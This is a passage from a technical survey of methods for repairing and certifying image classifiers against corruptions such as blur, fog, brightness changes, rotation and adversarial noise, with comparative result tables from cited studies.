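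Some of the damage may come from AugMix. Ren and colleagues describe DeepRepair as AugMix with style transfer added, and AugMix alone also did badly on JPEG compression and warping. The starting network probably matters too. In Qi and colleagues' tests, DeepRepair raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 85.0% to 87.2%, but a network that already classifies 96% of images correctly has more accuracy to lose.

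The last column shows gains in every row, and there were gains on the eight other corruptions too, so a repair need not cause damage. But the size of these gains is doubtful, because the failures were again noisy copies of test photographs and the clean originals apparently stayed in the test set. When Ren and colleagues repaired the same network with fog failures, its clean accuracy rose to 99.3%, and about 300 of its 374 errors on clean images disappeared. The network probably already got many of the photographs that fail in fog wrong without fog, so it may have learned their labels from the repair set.

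The version trained only on clean pictures largely avoids this problem, lowering accuracy only on impulse noise. However, the failures contributed little to its new architecture. When Ren and colleagues replaced them with 1,000 ordinary training pictures, rotated, sheared or otherwise altered, the resulting network scored 17.2% on the Gaussian-noise failures, within the run-to-run variation of the 18.3% in the table.

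### Repair rates under one set of rules

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier work, including DeepRepair, for repairing or evaluating networks with the wrong data. The study tested 16 methods on five image datasets and kept the repair set separate from the test set. Methods that retrain the whole network fixed 14.8% of errors on average, compared with 7.3% for methods that change neurons and 6.0% for those that change layers. They also turned the most correct answers into errors, affecting 1.9% of all test images, compared with 1.7% for neuron methods and 0.9% for layer methods. Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering overall accuracy, and ten of those used whole-network methods.

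Results were worse on larger networks. On ImageNet, Arachne corrected only 0.34% of a 249-layer network's errors. In this study, DeepRepair introduced errors on only 0.48% of test images on average, but these were ordinary images, so the result does not contradict the damage that Ren and colleagues found on other corruptions.

You et al. also attacked the repaired networks with bounded noise. HUDD, which groups failures by the network's internal heat maps and retrains on similar images, made the networks easier to fool on every dataset. Combining the repaired network's answers with those of the original reduced several side effects, but it requires running both networks.

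*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes attempts to correct failures without causing new errors on any training or test image. This requirement left zero or one successful repairs. Failures on partly hidden objects were especially difficult to correct because the hidden part varies in size and position.

RepTran's recent results are much better. On average it corrected 74.7% of the targeted errors and broke 1.5% of correct answers, while Arachne corrected 17.1% and broke 0.2%. Whether RepTran's repair reduces total errors depends on how common the targeted error is. If a network is right on 90% of images, breaking 1.5% of those answers adds errors on 1.35% of all images. Correcting 74.7% of the targeted errors offsets this only if they make up at least 1.8% of all images.

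### How blur, weather and warping complicate a repair

An engineer who repairs a network against bounded noise can generate any number of examples, because the norm bound defines the whole set. But a blurred photograph from a street camera doesn't come with its blur length and direction. Suppose harmful motion blur has ten possible lengths and twelve possible directions, or 120 combinations. A hundred failures spread evenly at random would cover about 57% of them, and a hundred failures from one windy afternoon would cover far fewer. The network might then learn to handle 10-pixel horizontal blur and still fail on 20-pixel vertical blur.

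This is an inference that the experiments above could not test, because Qi, Ren and their colleagues took their repair sets from the same fixed corruptions as their test images. The failures therefore already covered the settings that mattered. Ren and colleagues did measure how a larger repair set affected the architecture search. With 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 randomly chosen failures, the new network classified 14.1%, 15.2% and 11.8% of the remaining failures correctly. Variety helped more than adding failures did. In the version trained on the failures, choosing 1,000 that differed strongly from the training images gave 87.8%, compared with 82.9% for a random 1,000.

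*AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025) repairs a network by making it attend to the same regions in a clean image and its corrupted copy, and reports better results on ImageNet-C than earlier methods. The method needs both versions of each image. A misclassified image from a real camera has no clean version, so an engineer would first have to identify the corruption and imitate it on clean images.

The fault may also be harder to locate, because blur changes edges across the whole picture and every later layer then receives altered input. Vares and Johnson (2025), in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, argue that wrong predictions come from a combination of structure, data and interactions between neurons rather than from one faulty part, but they do not test this. ArchRepair's evidence is mixed and comes from failures on clean images. In ResNet-18, the ten most suspicious neurons all lay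 in one block, but of roughly the top 150, 50 lay in that block and 47 and 40 in two others. In ResNet-50, most of the top 150 lay in a single block. The idea that blur or rain spreads the fault more widely than noise is still an inference.

Repairs for one kind of damage can harm another, as Ren and colleagues measured with DeepRepair. They also measured how far the benefits of their own method carry over:

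| Repair set | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 56.4% | 82.1% |
| Glass-blur failures | 63.9% | (target) | 86.3% |
| Fog failures | 32.1% | 70.1% | 92.8% |
| Pixelation failures | 43.8% | 65.5% | 81.5% |

Repairing the network using its glass blur failures nearly doubled its accuracy on Gaussian noise, while using its fog failures did not improve that accuracy. Repair with fog failures helped most with contrast, which is plausible because fog lowers contrast. The overlap with test photographs may inflate all these gains, but it doesn't explain why they differ so much.

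Weather, seasons and cameras also change after a repair. Qi and colleagues advise repairing a network for a particular environment, because no repair can prepare it for every possible scene. A repair set collected in autumn fog may therefore help little with grainy pictures taken on winter nights, and a new camera may need a new repair set. The fog row in the table is consistent with this, but these experiments did not follow a deployed camera over time.

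### Repairs guided by adversarial images

Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025), in *DeepProv*, tested whether a repair guided by one attack protects against others. Their method edits the activations, the values that neurons produce while the network processes an image, and leaves the weights unchanged. It switches off neurons that are active only on attacked images and moves other suspicious activations towards their usual values on clean images. It keeps an edit only if accuracy on attacked images rises by more than accuracy on clean images falls.

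The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All the attacks add bounded noise. SPSA estimates the gradient from random trial changes. SIT makes copies of the picture, shifts, flips or rotates separate blocks in them, and calculates the noise over these copies so that it works on more networks.

| Attack that guided the repair | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | SIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
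| None | 11.1 | 3.1 | 24.1 | 0.8 |
| FGSM | 64.7 | 65.9 | 42.3 | 12.0 |
| PGD | 39.0 | 63.3 | 20.0 | 9.1 |
| SPSA | 15.8 | 14.6 | 44.2 | 6.3 |
| SIT | 5.1 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 17.7 |

The FGSM repair also worked well against PGD, which repeats the same kind of step. But the SIT repair made the network much weaker against SPSA and halved its accuracy under FGSM. If a repair can fail to carry over between two kinds of bounded noise, there is little reason to expect it to carry over from noise to blur or warping, although DeepProv did not test that.

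DeepProv's results also depend on a detector that flags inputs that look adversarial, because editing activations on every image worked poorly for this network. Ben Hmida and colleagues describe no attack designed to evade the detector or counteract the edits, so the figures probably overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about the repair.

The best single layer to edit was a late one against FGSM, the one before it against PGD, and one of the earliest against SPSA. Editing one layer accounted for most of the improvement against each attack. Editing all layers raised accuracy under FGSM only from 58.2% to 64.7%. A local repair can therefore work reasonably well for bounded noise.

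*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also relies on faults being concentrated in a few neurons. It estimates each neuron's contribution to the wrong output with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among players. An evolutionary search then jointly adjusts the neurons that appear to contribute most. On a score that combines protection with preserved accuracy, the method beat an earlier one by up to 5.8% against adversarial attacks, and it typically reduced accuracy by less than 2%. The paper defines these attacks as imperceptible perturbations, which excludes visible blur and rain.

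The closest examples of repair with optimised non-additive changes are the earlier experiments that trained networks on StyleAT's altered faces and on ABBA's motion blur. Both generate training examples from a known attack, so the engineer doesn't have to infer the problem from a handful of failures.

### Changing the camera or the preprocessing

Yu and colleagues relate network repair to software engineers' distinction between repairing a program and healing it. Repair changes the source code, while healing restores normal operation as the program runs, without changing the code. Cleaning up an image before it reaches the network is closer to healing. *Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Control* (2025) applies this approach to systems that steer by camera, and the deraining and deblurring networks described earlier do the same for classifiers.

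Repair can be simpler if one known fault causes most of the failures. For example, if objects cross the picture at 400 pixels per second and the shutter stays open for 1/50 of a second, each object smears over 8 pixels. Shortening the exposure to 1/200 of a second reduces the smear to 2 pixels, but the sensor receives a quarter of the light, so the picture becomes noisier. An engineer who makes this change should check that the network handles noise better than blur.

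If the weights are left unchanged, the network still gives the same answer to any image that skips the new processing. This avoids the broken answers that You and colleagues counted, provided the software processes only damaged images. If it processes every image, it can spoil good ones, as NAPPure did on CIFAR-10. An attacker can also target the restoration network itself.

Qi, Ren and their colleagues compared their repairs with other ways of retraining and redesigning networks, not with restoration, so their results don't show which works better on the same failures. Deraining raised Inception-v3's accuracy on rainy photographs by about 28 points, a larger gain than any in the ArchRepair table, though on different pictures and a different network. When the kind of damage is known and a restoration network for it exists, trying that first takes little effort and is easy to undo. Repairing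 the network makes more sense when the failures have several causes, or when restoration doesn't help the network recognise objects that people still can.

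## Proofs that cover a whole family of transformations

Engineers who repair a network from examples can only check it on more examples, and even thousands of test images leave gaps because a blur's length or a fog's density can take any value in a range. A proof can cover the whole range if the images in it can be defined exactly. Researchers have produced such proofs for blur, brightness, rotation and a simple kind of fog. They apply to a mathematical model of each change, which real lenses and weather don't follow exactly.

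### Describing every allowed image

For a picture x with the correct label y, the statement to prove has this form:

for every ε in Ω, the network gives f(x, ε) the label y

A proof uses the same transformation f and allowed settings Ω as the attacker's problem, but it has to show that no setting in Ω is harmful, while an attacker needs to find only one that is. Before a proof can cover "a slightly foggy version of this photograph", someone has to choose a formula for fog and a range for each of its settings.

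How hard the proof is depends partly on the shape that these images form when each pixel value is treated as a coordinate. If the picture is fixed and no value is clipped at black or white, three of the earlier transformations are linear in their parameters:

- An exposure map multiplies each fixed pixel value by a factor.
- A blur kernel adds up fixed pixel values, each multiplied by a weight.
- A fixed rain layer R of strength s gives x + sR.

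If an image has two pixels with values of 100 and 200, multiplying both by the same brightness factor between 0.9 and 1.1 produces exactly the straight segment from (90, 180) to (110, 220). If each pixel has its own factor, the possible images fill a rectangle with corners at (90, 180), (110, 180), (90, 220) and (110, 220). With more pixels and more parameters, the shape is a polytope, a flat-sided solid completely determined by its corners.

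Blur works the same way. Suppose a blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average, where each neighbour has weight w and the pixel itself has weight 1 − 2w, and the end values are repeated at the borders. A row of pixels with values 50, 50 and 200 then becomes 50, 50 + 150w and 200 − 150w. As w rises from 0 to 1/3, the row moves along a straight segment from the original to 50, 100, 150.

A blurred image changes linearly with the weights of the blur, but generally not with its width, because the weights of a Gaussian kernel depend on the width through an exponential. Clipping pixel values at 255 also bends the path that an image follows as it brightens. If the first two pixels start at 100 and 200 and brighten by up to 50%, they follow a straight line to (127.5, 255), after which only the first keeps rising, to 150. An engineer can treat this path as two line segments.

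### Movements that leave the straight line

Transformations that move pixels are different because the images they produce need not lie on the straight segment between the first and last images. Suppose a bright dot in the row [200, 0, 0] slides to the right, with interpolation between pixels. The row becomes [100, 100, 0] after half a pixel, [0, 200, 0] after one pixel and [0, 0, 200] after two. The midpoint between the first and last rows is [100, 0, 100], which has two dim dots, and no shift of the original produces it.

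A sideways shift follows a path made of straight pieces with bends between them. If a displacement field moves a pixel both sideways and down, the interpolation weights are products such as (1 − u)(1 − v), so the path curves. Rotation also involves the sine and cosine of the angle. Changing the strength of a fixed rain layer is linear, but changing the rain's direction moves each streak across different pixels.

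A researcher can enclose a curved set in a polytope and prove the statement for the whole polytope. A proof for the polytope also holds for the curved set, but the polytope also contains pictures outside that set, like the one with two dots, and the proof fails if the network misclassifies any of them.

### Repairing every point on a line of fog

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) repaired a handwritten-digit classifier that was right on 96.5% of clean images but only 20.0% of the foggy images in the repair set. They drew a straight line in pixel space from each clean digit to its foggy copy and required the repaired network to give the correct label at every point on the line.

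The method relies on ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same neurons are active, the network's scores are a linear function of the image. The space of images therefore divides into regions, each with its own linear formula for the scores.

Changing a weight normally changes both the formulas and the borders between regions, which makes the effect of a repair hard to calculate. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using two copies of the network. The first copy never changes and only decides which neurons are active. The second copy uses those decisions to compute the scores, and the repair changes its weights. The borders then stay where they were, and the scores depend linearly on the weights of any single layer in the second copy. The repair has four steps:

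1. Draw a line from each clean image to its foggy copy.
2. Cut the line wherever it crosses a border between regions.
3. At both ends of every piece, require the correct label's score to be at least as high as every other score. These ends are the key points.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the smallest change to one layer that meets all the requirements.

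Suppose the correct digit leads by 3 points without fog, leads by 1 at 40% fog and trails by 2 at full fog, and that the line crosses a border only at 40%. The lead changes at a constant rate along each piece, so the network starts to fail at 60% fog. If a repair gives the correct digit a lead at 0%, 40% and 100%, the digit also leads at every amount in between. The lead at 40% must be checked once for each piece, because the repair can affect the two sides differently.

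The table shows the results for 100 lines, with accuracy in per cent. Fine-tuning means continuing ordinary training on the repair examples, here with as many random points from the lines as there were key points.

| Repair | Clean digits | Unseen foggy digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 19.5 | – |
| Provable, second layer | 94.1 | 62.4 | 10 min 56 s |
| Provable, third layer | 90.6 | 65.5 | 18 s |
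| Fine-tuning, small steps | 93.3 | 79.5 | 2 s |
| Fine-tuning, large steps | 65.1 | 57.2 | 3 s |

The proof covers only the points on the 100 lines. The network still misclassified about a third of the other foggy digits, and the third-layer repair lowered accuracy on clean digits by 5.9 percentage points. Finding the smallest change to the weights doesn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy.

Fine-tuning with small steps did much better on unseen fog, so the method with the guarantee did not have the best average accuracy. But fine-tuning was sensitive to its settings. With 50 lines, large steps lowered clean accuracy by 85 points. Provable repair also compared better with few examples. With ten lines, repairing the second layer gained 30.7 points on unseen fog and lost 1.3 on clean digits, whereas fine-tuning with small steps gained 27.5 and lost 8.3.

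If the linear program has no solution, no change to the chosen layer of the second copy can meet the requirements. In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to repair an ImageNet classifier using 752 photographs that such networks often get wrong. They found a repair for seven of the ten layers and proved that none existed for two. The calculation for the remaining layer timed out.

The method doesn't extend easily to more parameters. The 100 lines produced 16,024 key points, or about 80 pieces per line with two ends each. For a family with n parameters, the number of regions should in theory grow roughly as the number of neurons to the power n. In practice, the software could handle only lines and two-dimensional regions. For a five-input network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten two-dimensional slices of the unsafe region instead of the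 whole. An exposure map with ten separate brightness factors would have far too many parameters for the software.

### Provable repair since 2021

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) introduced REASSURE, which adds a small patch network for each failure and leaves the rest almost untouched. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) introduced APRNN, which removed the need for a second copy of the network. APRNN changes the weights of one layer and the biases (constants added to each neuron's input) of that layer and later ones. It can in principle handle polytopes of any dimension, and it has repaired large ImageNet networks such as ResNet152.

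APRNN requires each neuron to stay in the same state, active or inactive, at every corner of the polytope. This makes the problem linear but rules out some repairs that would work. APRNN also becomes slow and memory-intensive when the polytope has many corners. A 16-dimensional box has 65,536, and *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that APRNN needs over 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory for one such region.

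ProRepair changes a network's early layers, which extract features, and leaves the final layers alone. For a region of inputs, it calculates bounds on the network's scores, searches for the worst input, repairs the network there and checks the bounds again. If the check fails, it splits the region in two and repeats the process. In its developers' tests, ProRepair repaired all 36 faulty versions of the aircraft network, while APRNN repaired 8.

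Ma and colleagues also compared four tools, including Sotoudeh and Thakur's PRDNN, on corrupted digits, using 100 images of each corruption as the repair set. The table gives the percentage accuracy on other images with the same corruption.

| Corruption | Before | PRDNN | APRNN | REASSURE | ProRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 23.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 | 23.2 | 81.9 |
| Brightness | 39.9 | 45.3 | 65.8 | 39.9 | 83.5 |
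| Motion blur | 73.4 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 73.4 | 87.8 |
| Rotation | 81.4 | 82.1 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 85.4 |

ProRepair gained the most in every row and lost at most 2.6 points on clean digits. REASSURE lost nothing on clean digits but gained nothing on unseen images, because it works almost like a list of corrected answers. In this test, the guarantees cover only the 100 images in each repair set, so the gains on other images are ordinary test results.

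ProRepair can prove statements about regions, but each region must be a box, in which every input value varies independently within its own range. The smallest box around the segment from (90, 180) to (110, 220) is the whole rectangle, including (110, 180), where one pixel brightens and the other darkens. For a photograph, a box that contains every uniform brightening of up to 10% also contains noise of up to 10% at every pixel, which is much harder to resist than the brightening. An engineer could add a fixed layer in front of the network that turns a brightness factor into an image, so that the box limits the factor instead of the pixels, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

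Other recent tools have similar limits. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) repairs a network within norm balls around known inputs, but returns it without a guarantee if the algorithm runs out of attempts. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Zhe and Thakur, 2024) guarantees repairs to vision transformers, but only for a finite set of images.

Computers store weights with limited precision, which adds a further difficulty. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether changing at most k weights can make a network correct on a whole polytope. When the weights are limited to a finite grid, this problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains questions of the form "is there a repair that works for every input?" Many computer scientists expect the hardest problems in this class to be harder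 than those whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

Practical tools instead search over continuous weights and round them afterwards. The smallest possible repair usually only just meets some of its constraints, so rounding can violate them. An engineer should verify the network again after rounding.

### Why a pixel-noise certificate covers so little

A certificate is a proof about a network as it stands. The certified L2 radius of 0.64 in the earlier randomised smoothing example would have to be 11 times larger to cover the three-pixel blur of a single edge, and 24 times larger to cover moving that edge by one pixel.

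Stronger noise can't close this gap. Certifying the shift with a 90% vote would take noise with a standard deviation of about 12, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no classifier could recognise anything in a picture that noisy. Certifying a rotation of even a few degrees runs into the same problem, because a rotation moves most of the edges.

### Adding noise to the parameters

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) proposed randomising the transformation instead of the pixels. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extended this to more transformations and obtained better certificates. To certify brightness, for example, the defender makes many copies of the image, adds a random amount of brightness to each, classifies them all and takes a vote.

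If an attacker has already brightened the image by b, the random shifts simply centre on b instead of zero. With Gaussian shifts of standard deviation σ and a share p of votes for the top label, the answer provably stays the same as long as

|b| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the usual formula for randomised smoothing, but the radius now measures a change in brightness instead of L2 distance, so the range of brightness shifts it covers no longer depends on image size. With σ at 40% of the full brightness range, the top label needs about 84% of the votes for the certificate to cover every shift of up to 40%.

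The argument works because two brightness shifts add up to a single one. Two Gaussian blurs also combine into one, and their squared standard deviations add, so blurring with a standard deviation of 3 pixels and then 4 gives the same result as blurring once with 5.

A blur can't have a negative width, so Li and colleagues drew the squared width from an exponential distribution, with a mean of 10 on ImageNet. An attacker who adds 36 to the squared width can make any range of total blur at most about 37 (e^3.6) times as likely. If fewer than about 1.4% of the votes were wrong before the attack, fewer than half can be wrong afterwards, so the answer doesn't change.

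### The error from interpolation

Rotations don't combine exactly, because each one interpolates between pixels. In the one-dimensional example of the moving dot, shifting 200, 0, 0 by one pixel gives 0, 200, 0, but shifting it by half a pixel twice gives 50, 100, 50. Likewise, rotating a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30. The defender therefore can't treat the attacker's rotation as a simple change to the random angle.

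Li and colleagues return to pixel noise for rotation, but use it only to cover small gaps between angles:

1. Rotate the picture to many closely spaced angles.
2. Apply ordinary randomised smoothing at each angle and find the smallest certified L2 radius, R.
3. Calculate a number M that is at least as large as the L2 distance from any rotation in the range to the nearest rotated copy.
4. If every copy gets the correct label and M is smaller than R, the certificate covers the whole range.

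To find M, they measure the distances at a second, much finer set of angles and add an upper limit on how much the picture can change between those angles. This requires only image processing, without running the classifier. In one CIFAR-10 setting, they used 556 angles with 200 finer ones between each neighbouring pair, and the calculation took less than 2 seconds per image.

### Certified accuracy

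Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which the certificate covers the whole range. The table shows Li and colleagues' results on 500 ImageNet photographs, in per cent. The last column gives the accuracy under the attacks they tried of an ordinary network that classified 74.4% of clean images correctly.

| Change | Limit | Certified | Same network, clean images | Ordinary network, attacked |
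|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation of 6 pixels | 51.6 | 59.2 | 8.2 |
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0 | 72.2 | 18.4 |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4 | 46.2 | 37.0 |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4 | 50.8 | 49.8 |

The brightness certificate lowers accuracy only a little and gives a great deal of protection. The rotation and scaling certificates lower accuracy far more, because the network has to classify images with strong pixel noise. Under the same attacks, the network certified for scaling classified 36.4% of images correctly, compared with 49.8% for the ordinary network. A stronger attack might lower the ordinary network's accuracy, but it can't push the certified network's below 26.4%, apart from the 0.1% chance of error that Li and colleagues allow in each certificate. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds.

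On ImageNet, they also certified a mixture of blur, shifts of up to 10 pixels, and brightness and contrast changes of up to 20%, with a smaller maximum blur than in the table. Certified accuracy was 32.8%. *GSmooth* (2022) later extended certificates to other kinds of blur, for which two blurs in a row don't equal a single blur of the same kind. Its certified accuracy was 67.4% for Gaussian blur, 39.7% for rotational blur and 25.0% for defocus blur, though the limits on these blurs are not directly comparable.

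### Real changes outside the model

All of these guarantees depend on how well the formula matches the real change. Each point on Sotoudeh and Thakur's line is a mix of a clean digit and one fixed foggy copy, so the line covers different strengths of that fog pattern but not other patterns.

Even changing only the density of real fog doesn't move the picture along a straight line if the scene has depth. In the haze formula, doubling the distance squares the share of light that gets through. Take two objects with a pixel value of 50, one twice as far away as the other, and atmospheric light of 230. In dense fog that lets through 25% of the nearer object's light, their values are about 185 and 219. At half the density, they are 140 and 185. On the straight line from the clear picture to the dense fog, the farther object is at about 163 when the nearer one is at 140, which is 22 levels below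 the value the formula gives. A proof that covers only the line therefore doesn't cover the lighter fog.

Li and colleagues' brightness certificate assumes no clipping. If the brightness rises by 40% of the full range, a pixel at 200 goes to 302 in the formula, but a camera records 255. Rounding to whole grey levels also matters, because it typically changes a 224 by 224 colour image by about 0.44 in L2, even though nobody could see the difference. To allow for imprecise transformations, Li and colleagues also certified rotation together with brightness changes and extra noise, but they limited that noise to 0.05.

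*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) learns the allowed changes from data instead of defining them with a formula. The method finds the 500 images most similar to the input, works out the main directions in which they differ, and adds noise only along those directions. On 100 photographs of faces, certified accuracy at recognising a smile was 92%, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing at the same noise setting. The new method multiplies that setting by the variation among the similar images, so the two methods certify regions of different sizes as well as shapes.

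The certified region also has no width in any direction that those 500 images don't span, so a foggy copy of the photograph would almost certainly fall at least slightly outside it. The proof also uses noise directions calculated from the original image. A deployed system that receives only the altered image would have to find new neighbours, and the proof doesn't cover the resulting change in the noise.

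*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) calculates a direction of change from a text prompt, such as "round", and certifies how far the image can move in that direction before the label changes. According to the paper, such changes have no standard quantitative ground truth, so people have to judge from examples whether the direction matches what they mean by "rounder".

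Li and colleagues also tested their networks on changes that the certificate doesn't cover. They took the networks they had trained for the mixture of blur, shifts, brightness and contrast, and tested them on the harshest level of CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which include fog, snow and frost. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary network and 65.6% for AugMix. On ImageNet-C, it was 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary network and 25.7% for AugMix. However, none of AugMix's answers on ImageNet could be certified for the mixture.
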